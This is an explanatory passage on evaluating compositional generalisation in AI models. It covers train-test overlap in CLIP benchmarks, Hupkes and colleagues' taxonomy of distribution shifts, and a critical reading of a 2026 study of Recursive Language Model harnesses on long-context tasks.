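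When part of the training data is available, researchers can measure its overlap with the test set instead of assuming there is none. Peng, Uselis and colleagues did this for models that match images with captions in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*. They built test sets in which all, some or none of the feature pairings were familiar, and accuracy fell steadily as more of the pairings were new. For three existing benchmarks, they estimated familiarity from the overlap with COCO, a public collection of captioned photographs. This estimate is incomplete, but it is better than treating every test example as unseen.

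### Naming the kind of shift

Hupkes and colleagues propose a vocabulary that makes these differences explicit. They classify each experiment in five ways:

- its motivation: practical use, comparison with people, whether the model learned the task as intended, or fairness
- the type of generalisation: to new combinations, grammatical structures, tasks, languages or domains, or robustness to misleading patterns in the training data
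- the type of shift: in the inputs, in the correct answers for given inputs, in both, or assumed without a check
- the source of the shift: naturally different datasets, an artificial split of natural data, generated data on one side only, or generated data throughout
- the location of the shift: between which stages of pretraining, training and testing it occurs.

SCAN's length split always uses generated data and tests new combinations. The location and type of the shift depend on how researchers use it:

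| Use of the length split | Where the shift occurs | Type of shift |
|---|---|---|
| network trained from scratch | between training and test | inputs only |
| fine-tuned language model | between fine-tuning and test, with pretraining before both | inputs only for fine-tuning, unknown for pretraining |
| prompted language model | between pretraining and test | assumed |

A prompted model's score on the length split is hard to compare with a 2018 score because the cutoff does not limit what the model learned earlier (last row). In their review of 619 experiments, Hupkes and colleagues found that assumed shifts had become more common over five years. They consider this a move in the wrong direction and blame very large training collections that outsiders often cannot inspect.

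The motivation for a test affects which data suit it. The most common reason researchers gave for testing compositional generalisation was practical, although most of these tests used generated data. Such data are suited to testing whether a network has learned a rule, but they are weaker evidence of how a model will handle text from real users. Hupkes and colleagues offer a short form, the evaluation card, on which researchers can mark all five properties of each experiment.

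### Reading a length test from 2026

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, tested generalisation to inputs far longer than any SCAN command. They trained Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, with reinforcement learning on short tasks and tested it on long ones, with and without several harnesses. A harness is the software around a language model that controls what the model reads at each step and which tools it can use.

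The main harness, the Recursive Language Model (RLM), stores the long text in a Python session. The model writes code to inspect parts of the text and receives only what the code prints, up to 20,000 characters at a time. The code can also call the same model on pieces of the text, and these calls return short answers.

The largest increase in length was on MRCRv2, where the model has to reproduce one of several similar passages, called needles, in a long conversation. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 on the long tests, before and after training on a mixture of all six short tasks. "Model alone" means the model received the whole text as its input.

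| Task | Training (tokens) | Test (tokens) | Model alone | RLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCRv2 | 32K–64K, 2 needles | 2M–4M, 8 needles | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.02 → 0.88 |
| GraphWalks | up to 128K | 256K–1M | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.30 → 0.98 |
| LongBench-Pro | 32K | 256K | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.26 → 0.40 |
| OOLONG | 32K | 256K | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.32 → 0.60 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 8K | 32K | 0.24 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.75 |
| Ada-LEval | 8K | 128K | 0.28 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.46 |

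On MRCRv2, the number of needles grows fourfold along with the length, so the model has more similar passages to tell apart. This makes the score of 0.88 more impressive than it would be if only the length had grown, but a failure could have come from either change. The model's score without a harness is hard to interpret for that reason, and also because the model's standard input window holds only about 262,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues stretched the window with a standard technique, but report that examples beyond 2 million tokens all scored zero. At this length, comparing the scores with and without the harness mainly shows that the harness removes the need to read the whole text at once.

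The shorter tests are more informative about what the harness contributes besides handling long texts. On LongBench-Pro, where the test texts are about as long as the standard window, the trained model scored almost as well alone as with the RLM. On OOLONG-Pairs, the texts fit easily in the window, yet the RLM scored 0.75 and the model alone 0.28. Much of that advantage probably comes from dividing up the work and combining the results in code, which helps even when the text fits in the window.

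In the successful runs that Zhang and colleagues print, the model's own work had to change very little as the input grew. In one OOLONG example, the model wrote code that split the text into questions, sent them off in batches of 20 for labelling and counted the labels. This took 41 further calls for 787 questions and 321 for 6,374, but the program was essentially the same, much as `* 4 * 3` in the SCAN shorthand is no harder to write than `* 3`. Zhang and colleagues say that they are testing this division of labour. They argue that a good harness turns an unfamiliar long task into familiar short ones, so their results support a claim about the whole system, not about the network inside it.

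However, they count a short task as familiar if the model solves it reliably, without checking whether the model's training data contained anything similar. In Hupkes and colleagues' terms, the shift from short to long tasks is explicit, but any shift from pretraining is assumed.

The model also had help from the standard prompt, with its instructions to inspect the text first, plan how to divide the task, filter with code and delegate the reading in large batches. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the RLM runs without most of this advice, the results followed roughly the same trends except on MRCRv2, where the model learned a method that did not carry over to long inputs. The advice does not mention the particular task, but the most striking result in the table may depend on it.

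Step limits have the same role here as the end-of-sequence token on SCAN. Another harness, Pi, scored zero whenever it reached its limit of 30 model calls. On LongBench-Pro this happened in 54% of test runs until Zhang and colleagues added advice on searching the file and a warning that the limit was near. On a second set of benchmarks, the RLM reached its 40-step limit in 35.4% of runs before training on the short tasks and 16.6% after. Its average score rose from 15.3 to 22.3, and some of that gain may come from finishing more runs within the limit.

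The choice of settings also affects these scores. For the comparison in the table, Zhang and colleagues report the best version saved from each training run and describe no separate validation set. If they chose that version by its results on the long tests, the scores are somewhat too high. For the second set of benchmarks, they chose versions using separate validation tasks. Most of the long tests in the table are small, with 50 examples for MRCRv2 and 20 for OOLONG-Pairs, so differences of a few points mean little.

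Each task has only one training range and one test range, so the table cannot show where accuracy would start to fall. On MRCRv2, adding a test set with 8 needles in 32K–64K tokens and another with 2 needles in 2M–4M tokens would separate the effect of length from that of the number of needles. The shorter set fits in the model's standard context window, so researchers could also use it to compare the model fairly with and without a harness.
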